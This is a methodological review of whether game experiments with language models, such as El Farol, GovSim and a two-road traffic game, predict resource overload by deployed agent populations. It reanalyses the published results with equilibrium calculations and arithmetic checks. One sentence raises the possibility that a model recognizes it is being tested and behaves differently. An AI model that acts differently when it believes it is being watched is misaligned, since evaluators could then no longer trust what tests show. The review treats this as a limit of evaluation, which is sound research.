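# Whether language-model game simulations predict the behavior of deployed agent populations

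## What the experiments are meant to predict

In a resource-competition game, each player is a language model that decides every round whether to use a resource that cannot serve all the players at once. What a player gets depends on how many others make the same choice. Researchers run these games because companies and individuals now give work to programs that run on language models, and those programs share networks, programming interfaces, code repositories and computing capacity. When too many programs try to use the same service at once, it slows down or fails. If the results carry over to deployed programs, the games would be an inexpensive way to predict when this will happen without disrupting real services.

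Two cases from 2026 give an idea of how far the experimental results must generalize. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four commercial language models answer GO or STAY in every round. In their main four-player setting, a round turned out badly whenever more than two models chose GO. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started eleven coding agents, programs that write and run software for a user, on one account with a rate-limited interface, which refuses or delays requests above a set rate. Three of the eleven failed mid-task, although the interface could have served all of them one after another. Both cases involve crowding, but the coding agents sent requests whenever their tasks needed them, without being asked to choose between going and staying.

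### The terms and the game

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, together with the code that carries them out. The code around the model is the scaffold: prompts, tools, memory, timeouts, scheduling, the rules for retrying a failed request. A deployed agent population consists of many such agents, run by different owners for real work and drawing on the same services. (The eleven coding agents had a single owner, so they were a tidier group than that.)

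External validity is how far a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain by betraying the other. They ask whether an agent that is greedy in this game will also be greedy in a complicated negotiation over real resources.

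The GO/STAY game comes from economics. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to visit El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when fewer than 60 people are there. They know only past attendance. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if all expect an empty bar, all go and fill it. Arthur later explained in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that he wanted a toy problem to illustrate indeterminacy, and that solving it was not quite the point. Zambrano (2004) wrote the problem as a game and computed its equilibria.

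In the version that Mori and Johnson use, N players choose at the same time, C is the capacity, and A is the number who go:

- GO pays +1 if A ≤ C and −1 if A > C.
- STAY pays +1 if A > C and −1 if A ≤ C.

A round with A > C is an overload. The prompt gives each model N, C, the payoff rule and the attendance in recent rounds, usually the last five to ten. It does not reveal that the other players are also language models, and the players cannot talk to each other.

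Several other games resemble El Farol. In the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang developed from it in 1997, players pick one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. In a congestion game, players choose among resources, such as roads, and each resource gets worse as more players pick it. In a commons game, players share a stock that regrows, such as a forest, so heavy use leaves less for everyone later. In GovSim, a commons game for language models, most groups of models fail to preserve the stock, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

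It is easy to choose a game that doesn't match the deployment it is meant to represent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate-limited interface shared by many users' assistants as a motivating example. In the paper's commons game, a single round in which everybody extracts intensively from a full stock destroys it permanently. A per-minute quota refills even if it was overused the minute before, so it is more like a bar that can be overcrowded on any given night than a forest that can be cut down for good.

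### Stand-ins for people, and models as themselves

Researchers put language models into games for two quite different purposes. One is to learn about people. The economist John Horton argued in 2023 that language models are "computational models of humans" that can serve as synthetic subjects in economic experiments. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses that view. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) examines the same use on a larger scale, with populations of agents standing in for individual people.

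The other purpose is to learn about the models themselves. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, want researchers to observe what agents do in context, much as a biologist observes animals. Only this second purpose bears on deployed agents, and it changes what counts as a failure. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), whether the agents need to resemble people depends on the claim being made. A model that plays El Farol as no human would is a bad stand-in for people, but this is not a failure when the model itself is being studied. The relevant comparison is then with the same model's behavior in deployment.

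### The case for prediction

The argument for treating the games as forecasts has three premises: the model in the game is the same software that people deploy, the game keeps the features that matter, and the model behaves in the game as it does elsewhere.

A psychologist who studies students to learn about stock traders has to worry that the two groups behave differently. The same-software premise is appealing because an experimenter who queries GPT-4 to learn about GPT-4 seems to avoid this problem. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, takes the premise furthest. He had seven players, running small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters, compete for a resource. He calls the experiment "not a proxy model" of coordination among devices, since devices would run models of just this kind. He then moves directly to advice, saying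 that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should install "identical cheap firmware", but that with five stations it should pay for diverse models that learn.

But look at what does the acting in his experiment. Each model receives a string of digits, the recent attendance figures, and assigns probabilities to the next digit. Outside code adds up the probabilities for all digits from 0 to C. The sum, p_LLM, is the model's implied chance that there will be room. The code then mixes in a "disposition" p_i between 0 and 1 and flips a coin that comes up GO with probability

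p_eff = p_i · p_LLM + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_LLM).

A player follows the model's forecast when p_i = 1 and does the opposite when p_i = 0. When p_i = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the model forecasts, and one of the seven players starts at this value in the versions with adjustable dispositions. The "identical cheap firmware" corresponds to a baseline that Johnson calculates for players who each flip a coin weighted to C/N, a calculation that doesn't use a language model.

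The other experiments use different kinds of player. Mori and Johnson ask a model for a decision every round, and in some runs their code then reverses the answer with probability 0.15. Willis and colleagues ask a model once for a strategy in prose, have the same model turn it into a Python program, and let the program play. They say openly that they use "agent" in the game theorist's sense, not to mean a model with tools and a scaffold.

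So the premise may hold for the model but not for the agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that behavior usually comes from a model working within a system of memory, tools and feedback, rather than from the model alone. Reid and colleagues go further, saying that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool means testing a different agent. They recommend configuring simulated agents exactly as they will run in deployment. This is sound advice for the case they write about, a company that owns all of its agents, but nobody can follow it for a population with a thousand owners who keep their prompts private.

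An experiment could test this premise by changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed, then changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. If overload depends on the scaffold rather than the model, the game was used to study the wrong component.

### What the game leaves out

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) splits a decision problem into what the agent observes, what it can do, what earns it reward and how its surroundings respond. To examine the premise about features, the table uses this split to compare El Farol with a shared online service. A few additional rows cover differences that fit the split less neatly.

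| | El Farol game | Agents on a shared service | What the difference could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Attendance in recent rounds | The agent's own delays and errors, sometimes its remaining quota | Agents lack a common history, though one outage may hit them all |
| Action | GO or STAY, everyone at once | Requests of varying size at any moment; some wait in a queue | Excess demand can turn into delay |
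| Timing | The model decides each round | The scaffold often decides, through timeouts and retry rules | The model's reasoning may barely affect the load |
| Reward | A stated payoff of +1 or −1 | Completion of an assigned task | Staying away earns nothing |
| Capacity | Fixed | Often elastic: the operator can add machines | The overload threshold moves |
| After an overload | The next round starts afresh | Failed requests come back, and unfinished work may be lost | One overload can feed the next |
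| Population | Three or four players, constant | Unknown and changing | C/N has no steady value |
| Operator | None | Can refuse, delay, block or charge | Crowding meets a ceiling or a price |

Mori and Johnson acknowledge several of these gaps, including the fixed capacity, the lack of queues and auctions, and groups far smaller than any real infrastructure would have.

The difference in rewards between the game and deployment probably deserves more attention than it gets. In the game, a player who avoids a crowded bar scores as much as one who gets a seat in a quiet one. A coding agent that avoids a crowded interface gains nothing, because it still has to use the interface to finish its task and can only choose when. This could make crowding worse than in the game, because delayed demand doesn't go away, or better, because an agent that can wait a minute doesn't have to compete for access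 now.

The operator row matters because the game leaves out the party with the strongest motive to prevent an overload, so a forecast based on the game alone describes a service that nobody manages. A company that sells access to an interface can see which account sends the most requests, and it can slow that account down or charge it more.

Researchers can test whether these omissions matter by adding one missing feature to the game at a time, such as a queue or a price, and checking whether the result holds. Engineering analysis of how services behave under load also helps, as do experiments in which agents share a real resource. Running more rounds of the same game cannot show whether the omissions matter.

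### Whether behavior stays put

Even if the software matches and the game has all the right features, the model could still act differently once deployed. Mori and Johnson gave their players one-line personality descriptions, and in three-player games the overload rate ranged from 25% with cautious players to 89% with optimistic ones. They accept that their exact wording may have partly produced the behavioral types they report. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that decisions in one environment may not transfer to another because the agents' values are unstable.

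Behavior may also shift for other reasons. Economists and physicists have written about El Farol for three decades, so a model may recognize the game and repeat the literature. It may also recognize that it is being tested, or its provider may soon replace it.

Researchers can test the effects of most differences between a simulated game and a deployment without using a deployed system. They can keep the payoffs and change the story, disguise the game, or rerun it on a later version of the model. The absence of real consequences is harder to test, because a model's answer about an imaginary power grid doesn't affect anyone's electricity. Only a comparison with agents doing real work can show whether that difference matters.

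### Direction, mechanism and size

How much all this matters depends on what the game is supposed to predict. The most modest prediction is the direction of an effect, such as whether more capable models will cause more or less overload. Other predictions are about why the effect occurs, or how large it is. These three kinds of prediction get harder roughly in that order.

Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. In Johnson's experiment, the more sophisticated populations do worse when capacity is below about half the number of players and better when it is above. Applying that result to a deployment requires knowing which side of the threshold it falls on. Johnson considers the ratio of capacity to players, C/N, knowable before deployment, which is true for seven cars sharing two chargers but not for a public interface that adds machines under load and has an unknown number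 of callers.

The cause of overload matters because it determines the remedy. Suppose four players share a resource with a capacity of two, so overload occurs when three or more go. If all four always make the same choice, and go half the time, overload occurs in 50% of rounds. If they choose independently and each goes about 61% of the time, overload also occurs in 50% of rounds. An observer who counts only overloads cannot tell these groups apart, yet breaking up the synchrony would help the first group and not the second, whose players already choose independently but go too often. Research that uses models as stand-ins for people has a similar problem. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the models reproduced the cooperation of human groups without reproducing how the individual people behaved.

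Size is the hardest, and arithmetic shows why. Mori and Johnson derive the variance of total demand when each player goes with probability p and any two players' choices have correlation ρ:

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four players, a capacity of two and p = 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of demand from 50% of capacity to 57%, which an experimenter could easily miss in a hundred rounds. With 1,000 players and a capacity of 500, the same correlation raises it from 3% to 32% and so accounts for most of the variation in demand.

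Reid and colleagues suggest correcting for weak external validity by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor that reflects how little one trusts the simulation. This works for rare failures but can give impossible rates for common ones. The large models in Mori and Johnson's four-player games overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and doubling that gives 145%. Multiplying by a positive factor also can't correct a result that points in the wrong direction.

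Willis and colleagues make a more limited claim. They simulate users who copy whichever assistants earn more, and they call the analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies where such copying tends to lead but doesn't estimate how fast any particular deployment would get there. A claim about direction with a proposed mechanism is much easier to defend than a predicted percentage.

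## The resource-competition experiments and their results

Mori and Johnson's boldest claim from these games is that larger language models overload a shared resource more often than smaller ones, and that both do so more often than players who flip coins. They base this on 43 runs with 154 players in total. Each run had three or four players, a capacity of one or two, and between 30 and 100 rounds. None of the six models they used is still a leading model. The large ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the small ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

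The experimenters prompted each model to choose the winning action as often as possible over many rounds and to give a short reason with each answer. The prompt also included three numbers as optional guidance, one of which was an attendance threshold of 0.5. In some runs, the experimenters added randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.7. In others, their code reversed some of the answers, so a model that answered GO in every round would actually go in about 85% of them.

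With four players and a capacity of two, the large models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the small models in 53.8%. Four players who each decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison of large and small models. Their runs vary the number of players, the capacity, the model size, the personality descriptions and the type of randomness all at once, and they report no confidence intervals or significance tests for the difference between the two groups. The personality descriptions are a particular problem because a single line of description can move the overload rate by more than 60 percentage points, while the gap between large and small models is only 19. A few more optimistic descriptions among the large models could therefore produce that gap. They say that separating the effect of size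 would take a fully factorial design, in which every model size is tested equally often under every other condition.

The title of their paper also includes the word "tribalism". They used a statistical procedure called k-means clustering to sort the 154 players by habits, such as how often they went. They named the clusters Opportunistic (48.1% of players, who went in 85% of rounds on average), Aggressive (27.3%, who went in 59%) and Conservative (24.7%, who went in 20%). K-means returns as many clusters as the experimenter requests, which here was three. The players couldn't communicate or tell each other apart, so the clusters are types of player and not tribes in any ordinary sense.

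### The coin-flip baseline is not an equilibrium

The coin flippers in the comparison go with probability C/N, which makes expected demand equal to capacity. This is a sensible target for a power grid operator but an odd standard for players who want to win, because a player surrounded by these coin flippers does better by always going.

To see why, let K be the number of other players who go. If K is at most C − 1, there is room for one more, and GO wins. If K is at least C + 1, the bar is overcrowded anyway, and STAY wins. If K is exactly C, the player loses either way: going tips the bar into overload, while staying leaves it just within capacity, when the payoff rule rewards only those who went. A player is therefore indifferent between the two actions when

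P(K ≤ C − 1) = P(K ≥ C + 1).

With four players and a capacity of two, each of the three others goes with probability p, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³, which simplifies to p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.653. This is the symmetric equilibrium, where every player goes with probability p and no player gains by changing it alone. The overload rate is then 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 57%.

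Against three players who flip fair coins, by contrast, GO wins half the rounds and STAY wins one in eight, so a model that follows its instruction to win as often as possible should go every time. Four skilled, self-interested players would produce slightly more overload than the small models' 53.8%, so that rate is no evidence that the small models reason badly. The large models are still about 16 points above the equilibrium rate, and that excess needs an explanation.

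The baseline looks even stranger in the three-player games. With a capacity of one, the equilibrium condition is (1 − p)² = p², so p is one half and the overload rate is 50%, against 25.9% for the capacity-matching baseline. With a capacity of two, STAY can never win, because if one player stays home, at most two go and the bar is within capacity. In the only symmetric equilibrium, everybody goes and loses in every round, so an observer can't judge from an overload how well the players reason.

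The four-player game has other equilibria besides the symmetric one. In one, two players always go and two always stay, which never produces an overload. In another, three always go and one always stays, which produces an overload every time. Game theory alone therefore doesn't predict a single overload rate, but it does show that 31.25% is not the rate to expect from players who are good at this game.

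Mori and Johnson accept part of this. In an appendix they distinguish a baseline for safety from a baseline for payoffs, and they calculate that at N = 3 and C = 1 the expected number of winners is highest when each player goes half the time. They do not work out the equilibrium. With four players and a capacity of two, the equilibrium does not maximize the number of winners. Equilibrium players each win 28% of rounds, while players who flip a coin each win 31%. Any one of the coin flippers could still gain by going more often. Testing whether models can forgo that gain would require asking them to protect the group, but the prompt asked each model to maximize its own payoff.

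The equilibrium also depends heavily on the payoff for staying home. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, give a version in which staying home always pays zero. If a player gains as much from an uncrowded bar as they lose from a crowded one, then with four players and a capacity of two, each goes out with probability exactly one half in equilibrium, and the bar is overcrowded 31.25% of the time. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026) analyzes a market-entry game in which each additional entrant lowers the payoff of all who enter, so expected entry in the symmetric equilibrium is a little below capacity. With the same four players and two places, each enters with probability one third, and more than two enter only 11% of the time.

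Perfectly calculating players would produce overload rates of 57%, 31% or 11% with the same population and capacity, depending on the payoff rule. The version with a zero payoff for staying away is probably the closest to deployment, since an agent earns nothing by staying away from a busy online service. Mori and Johnson's rule rewards staying home during an overload but punishes it at every other time, so the rule itself raises demand, independently of the language models' decisions.

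Doing worse than random players isn't unique to language models either. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had two to ten agents compete for a single prize. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards which actions to take. They scored worse than random players on all six of the paper's measures of turn-taking, even though they often scored above 0.9 on a conventional measure of fairness.

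### High demand or synchronized demand

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models move together because they reason alike from the same attendance figures. Their data fit a simpler explanation, that the models go too often.

Three-player groups with optimistic personalities overloaded a resource with a capacity of one in 89% of rounds. If each player independently goes with probability p, overload occurs with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is already 89% at p = 0.79. Similar reasoning isn't needed to explain the result, beyond whatever made all three models so likely to go.

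The authors also measured correlation directly, with a quantity they call effective diversity:

S_eff = N² / Σρ²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of players, including each player paired with itself, and ρ is the correlation between their choices. For three players it equals 3 if their choices are uncorrelated and 1 if they always move together. The optimistic groups scored about 2.98, which corresponds to a typical correlation of around 0.06. The coin-flip control scored 2.80, so by this measure the coin flippers were slightly *more* correlated than the language models, presumably by chance.

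The measure is flawed because a player who never changes its answer has no defined correlation with any other player, and the paper's code counts this as zero. The paper warns that a high score doesn't mean useful diversity when every player goes nearly all the time. The warning is fair, but it doesn't make correlation a good explanation of overload, because three players who nearly always go will overload a bar with one seat whether or not their choices are correlated.

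The experimenters' code, which forced some answers to be reversed, may have caused some of the remaining variation. The Opportunistic players played GO in 84.5% of rounds on average, close to the 85% that the reversals would produce from a model that always answered GO. The match could be a coincidence, since the cluster mixes players from different conditions and three players in the experiment played GO in every round.

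The paper reports effective diversity only for the three-player groups, so synchrony could still have contributed to overload in the four-player games. But it wasn't necessary there either, since independent players would match the large models' overload rate if they went 74% of the time, and the small models' if they went 64% of the time.

The overload contributions reported for the four-player games are also hard to reconcile with the headline result. Mori and Johnson define a player's overload contribution as the share of rounds in which the player went and the resource was overloaded. With a capacity of two, at least three players go in every overloaded round, so an overload rate of 72.5% requires the four contributions to total at least 217.5% (3 × 72.5%), an average of at least 54% per player. But Mori and Johnson report that 19 of the 20 players in their four-player, large-model experiments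 belong to the Aggressive cluster, whose members' contributions average 20.6%.

Averaging alone cannot explain a discrepancy this large. The Aggressive cluster has 42 members, and its 19 large-model players could have averaged at most 46% even if the other 23 had never contributed to an overload. If these 20 players come from the same runs as the 72.5% figure, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The paper does not establish that they do, and there is no contradiction if the runs differ. A run-by-run table would settle the question.

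### Johnson's technology ladder

A month later, Johnson published his experiment with seven small forecasting models, which seemed to explain when more sophisticated agents make crowding worse. The players competed for between one and six places, and Johnson compared five versions of the population, which he calls a technology ladder:

1. Players who each flip a coin weighted to C/N.
2. Identical models whose dispositions to follow or oppose the forecast adapt over time.
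3. Different models that always follow their own forecasts.
4. Different models with adapting dispositions.
5. The same as level 4, plus a program that sorts players with similar dispositions into groups.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the other three, with 20 random starts of 500 rounds each. When there were fewer than four places, the weighted coins produced the least overload and the identical adapting models the most. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload rates fell to nearly zero as capacity rose further. He found the same crossover between levels 4 and 5 in populations of 11 and 15.

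Johnson explains the crossover at one half by group size. At level 5 the seven players usually settled into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and overload depended on whether a whole group fitted into the available places. The starting dispositions could produce the same crossover more simply. They run evenly from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, so each player who leans toward a forecast has a counterpart who leans equally against it. If all the models made the same forecast, the average probability of going would therefore be exactly one half, whatever the forecast and however many places there were. Expected demand would be 3.5 players, and Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stays at around three or four even when capacity rises well above that.

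The table shows how often seven independent players would overload the resource if they flipped weighted coins, as at level 1, and if they flipped fair coins.

| Places for seven players | Coin weighted to C/7 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse with up to three places and better with four or more, so they reproduce the crossover without language models, learning or groups. At a capacity of one, fair coins overload the resource 94% of the time, compared with the 91.5% Johnson measured at level 5. The grouping program does have its own effect, since Johnson reports that it lowers overload by about 12 percentage points when there are two places. But the broad pattern seems to arise because demand stays near half the population's size as capacity changes.

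This also changes how to read the good results under abundance, because Johnson's main comparison counts overloads but not empty places. A population that sends three or four players to a resource with six places rarely overloads it, but leaves two or three places empty.

Under scarcity, the winning level uses a coin weighted to C/N, the capacity divided by the number of competitors. Someone has to know both numbers to set that weight, but the devices in Johnson's scenario know neither. The experiment therefore compares players who were given the right answer with players who had to guess, so it doesn't show that simple devices coordinate better than sophisticated ones.

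His finding that some individuals "profit handsomely" needs to be read with the same care. At a capacity of one, the level 5 players who tended to follow their forecasts won 84% of rounds, and the system overloaded in 91.5%. Players who go to the resource win only when it isn't overloaded, so going can account for wins in at most 8.5% of rounds. Their other wins, in at least 75% of rounds, came from staying away from an overcrowded resource, as when an electric car avoids a full charging station and doesn't charge.

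The experiment is a simulation that uses real language models as forecasting components. Johnson claims it is not a proxy because of the size of the models, which may well be realistic. But no devices took part, and all the computation for a full sweep ran on one graphics processor in about 90 minutes. On a real device, some component would have to do the job of the outside code, and if it knew the capacity, it might as well hand out reservations. Johnson also wrote the grouping mechanism himself and leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. He describes tests with physical devices as a natural next step, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this experiment already is one.

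Johnson cites the earlier games as a check that coordination failure isn't an artifact of small models. Those games had four players and two places, which puts them at the crossover, where his results suggest that sophistication should make little difference. Yet the large and small models there were 19 points apart. Because "sophistication" means model size in the earlier paper and added mechanisms in the later one, the two results neither contradict nor confirm each other.

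### Agents that talk, and agents that share a stock

The players in the two earlier experiments could not communicate, but the agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) could exchange messages with others nearby. The 20 agents, all running GPT-4o, moved one square at a time for 1,000 steps on a grid with a bar in the middle, and each kept a short written memory. Agents inside the bar were told that it was comfortable when fewer than 12 were there and uncomfortable otherwise. The prompt set no task and offered no payoff.

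In all ten runs, attendance at the bar rose to the crowding threshold and tended to settle slightly above it. Agents inside the bar chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable, but only 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. In one run, an agent repeatedly walked out and announced that it was making room for others.

This result can't be compared directly with the 72.5% overload in the four-player game because the two use different measures. A count of overloaded rounds would rate a bar that always holds 13 agents, when 12 is too many, as worse than a bar that swings between empty and full, because the first bar is slightly overloaded in every round. For a real service, the size of the excess often matters more, since one request too many may cause a short delay while a thousand too many may cause an outage. The bar experiment also gave the agents little reason to leave, because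 the only consequence of crowding was a line of text telling them they were uncomfortable.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which communication is also central. In its fishery version, agents share a lake, decide each month how many tons of fish to catch, and talk between harvests. The game ends if the stock collapses, but catching too little wastes fish that would have grown back. A second version replaces the lake with a pasture, and a third replaces it with factories that pollute.

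GovSim is old for this field, but its results have held up when others repeated the experiments. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reran it with eight models, from GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original. It also added a reversed version where agents have to remove harmful trash, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 all passed. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used the fishery to study how relationships between agents affect the group, with groups of three and five agents running newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B.

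*An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* (Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues, 2025) combines a shared environment with military conflict among 5 to 30 agents running GPT-4o mini. Groups were more likely to survive when the prompt gave them no strategy or an explicitly sustainable one. Other strategies sometimes led to ecological collapse or to a single aggressive winner.

Success in GovSim's fishery is weak evidence that a group of models will do well in the El Farol bar problem. In the fishery, every agent can make the same choice to catch less, and they can agree on it by talking. In El Farol, the bar is overcrowded if everyone goes and empty if everyone stays home, so the players have to make different choices. Being good at reaching agreement might therefore help a group of models in GovSim and hurt it in El Farol.

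### When identical models have to differ

Several experiments from 2026 test this directly. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, copies of the same model played each other in pairs. They did well in games where both should choose the same action, since two copies tend to favor the same one. In games where they should choose different actions, they still tended to choose the same one. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't help, because it gave neither a reason to be the one that yields.

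*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two agents had to pick different targets and completed no episodes at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely answer. Publicly naming one agent the leader and the other the follower didn't fix this. Raising the temperature made the agents choose differently on some steps, but it made them worse at tasks in which they had to pick the same target.

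*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded people and models for matching another player's answer in one treatment and for differing from it in another. The experimenters expected models to have an advantage in matching and a disadvantage in differing, and they expected the models' difficulty with randomizing to worsen that disadvantage.

Unlike these pairs, deployed agents usually have different tasks, start at different times and carry different histories, and any of these differences could break the tie. But they may not be enough when the agents run on the same model, and the results of a larger experiment are partly discouraging.

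In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. If n of the N travelers use a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and travelers who flip fair coins average 60.8 minutes. Coin flipping is the symmetric equilibrium in this game, so it is a fair standard here, though it wasn't in Mori and Johnson's game.

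In one version the agents received no public information and knew only their own road and travel time on the previous five days. Their trips averaged 96 minutes, and one run shows why. After a random start, the agents split 29 to 21. The next day all 29 on the slower road switched while 19 of the 21 on the faster road stayed, which put 48 of the 50 agents on the same road. From then on almost all the agents switched roads every day and congested whichever road they moved to.

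This is the kind of synchronized demand Mori and Johnson had in mind. Each agent used each road about half the time, as it would have by flipping a coin, so the average demand for each road was right. The extra 35 minutes came from agents choosing the same road at the same time. In the formula for the variance of total demand, this result corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.9 between any two agents. The agents' histories differed at first because they had taken different roads on the first day, but the differences disappeared once nearly all of them had been in the same jam.

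Public information shortened or lengthened the average trip, depending on what it said. A daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before reduced the average to 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road raised it to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that didn't happen. With a split of 47 to 3, any agent on the crowded road could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching. The agents' behavior was therefore far from an equilibrium, and all ten populations were still stuck when the experimenters extended the runs to 100 days.

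The results varied by model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning also pushed agents away from the emptier road, but it added only three to five minutes to the average trip. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning on averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning and never got completely stuck. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, whether or not the message contained the warning. These results don't support a simple rule that more capable models coordinate better or worse.

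Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with people. Twelve groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if everyone had chosen a road by coin flip. Some participants nearly always took the road that had been less crowded and others nearly always avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable over time. The agents varied much less. Ezaki and colleagues suggest this difference is one plausible reason people balanced better than the agents, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

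In mixed groups, the people learned to exploit the agents. With 15 agents and 5 people under the warning, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. A crowded deployed service will often have some users who aren't running the same model as everybody else, and an average over all users wouldn't show which of them the congestion affects most.

These results also warrant caution. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react to the same information, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other. The agents couldn't stay home or leave later. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, while a deployed population would contain several. Ezaki and colleagues note that mixing models under the same message would test whether diversity reduces the problem, but they didn't run that experiment.

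A group can fail by underusing a resource as well as by overloading it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents that leave a resource partly idle even though they share evidence that its capacity has increased. An operator who adds machines to relieve crowding could therefore pay for capacity that the agents don't use.

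## Effects of wording, rules and group size

Deployed agents have different prompts from the players in an experiment, follow different rules about who acts when, and are far more numerous. If changing one of these details changes the overload rate a lot, the rate measured in an experiment applies only to similar setups, and a forecaster has to know whether the deployment is one of them.

### Two sentences of personality

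The personality descriptions have the largest wording effect in the El Farol experiments. In one set of runs, Mori and Johnson gave all three players in a group the same two-sentence description and had them compete for a single place. The last column of the table shows how often each player would have to go to produce the measured overload if the players chose independently.

| Description | What the players read about themselves | Overload | Implied chance of going |
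|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | They avoid crowds and stay home when in doubt | 25% | 33% |
| Contrarian | They do the opposite of what most people will do | 70% | 64% |
| Trend-following | They expect low attendance to stay low | 81% | 72% |
| Optimistic | They expect the bar not to be too crowded | 89% | 79% |

This is close to the full possible range. If the experimenters' code reversed 15% of the answers in these runs, as the paper suggests, overload could only vary between about 6% and about 94%.

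But some of these descriptions come close to telling the player what to do. A player who prefers to stay home when in doubt has nearly been told to stay home, and one who expects an uncrowded bar is right to go, given that belief. The experimenters changed the players' beliefs and preferences but not the payoffs, so the 64-point range reflects instruction-following at least as much as sensitivity to phrasing. Rewording the rules without hinting at an answer would better isolate the effect of phrasing. Mori and Johnson tried minor rephrasings in pilot studies and report consistent tendencies, but they give no figures. They also ran no group of three neutral players in this setting, so it isn't clear how the models behave without a personality.

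Groups of three contrarians, players told to do the opposite of the majority, overloaded the bar in 70% of rounds. An instruction that seems likely to reduce crowding may therefore fail to do so. Mori and Johnson suggest that after several crowded rounds, each contrarian expects the others to stay away and decides to go. When all three reason this way, the bar fills up again.

### Stories, languages and stakes

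Other experimenters have kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the context. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four two-player games where each player either cooperates or defects. They told each game as five stories: a summit between two heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues who want the same promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times.

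To compare the influence of story and payoffs, Lorè and Heydari fitted a regression and measured how much worse it predicted the models' choices when they left a variable out. For GPT-3.5, the average story mattered about three times as much as the average game. For GPT-4, the average game mattered about three times as much as the average story, and for LLaMa-2 the games mattered only slightly more. GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the prompt, so leaving out any one variable made little difference to the predictions. Lorè and Heydari's description of it as highly sensitive to context is therefore true only relative to the payoffs, which had almost no effect on its choices.

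Under most of the stories, GPT-4 cooperated in two of the games and defected in the other two, much as if only the payoffs mattered. Under the story about friends, it cooperated in all four, even the prisoner's dilemma. Its explanation cited the value of the friendship, although the prompt described a one-time meeting. An experimenter who had left out that story would have concluded that framing had little effect on GPT-4.

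GPT-4 also played Snowdrift much like the prisoner's dilemma, usually defecting in both. In Snowdrift, each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, which makes it the closest of the four games to El Farol.

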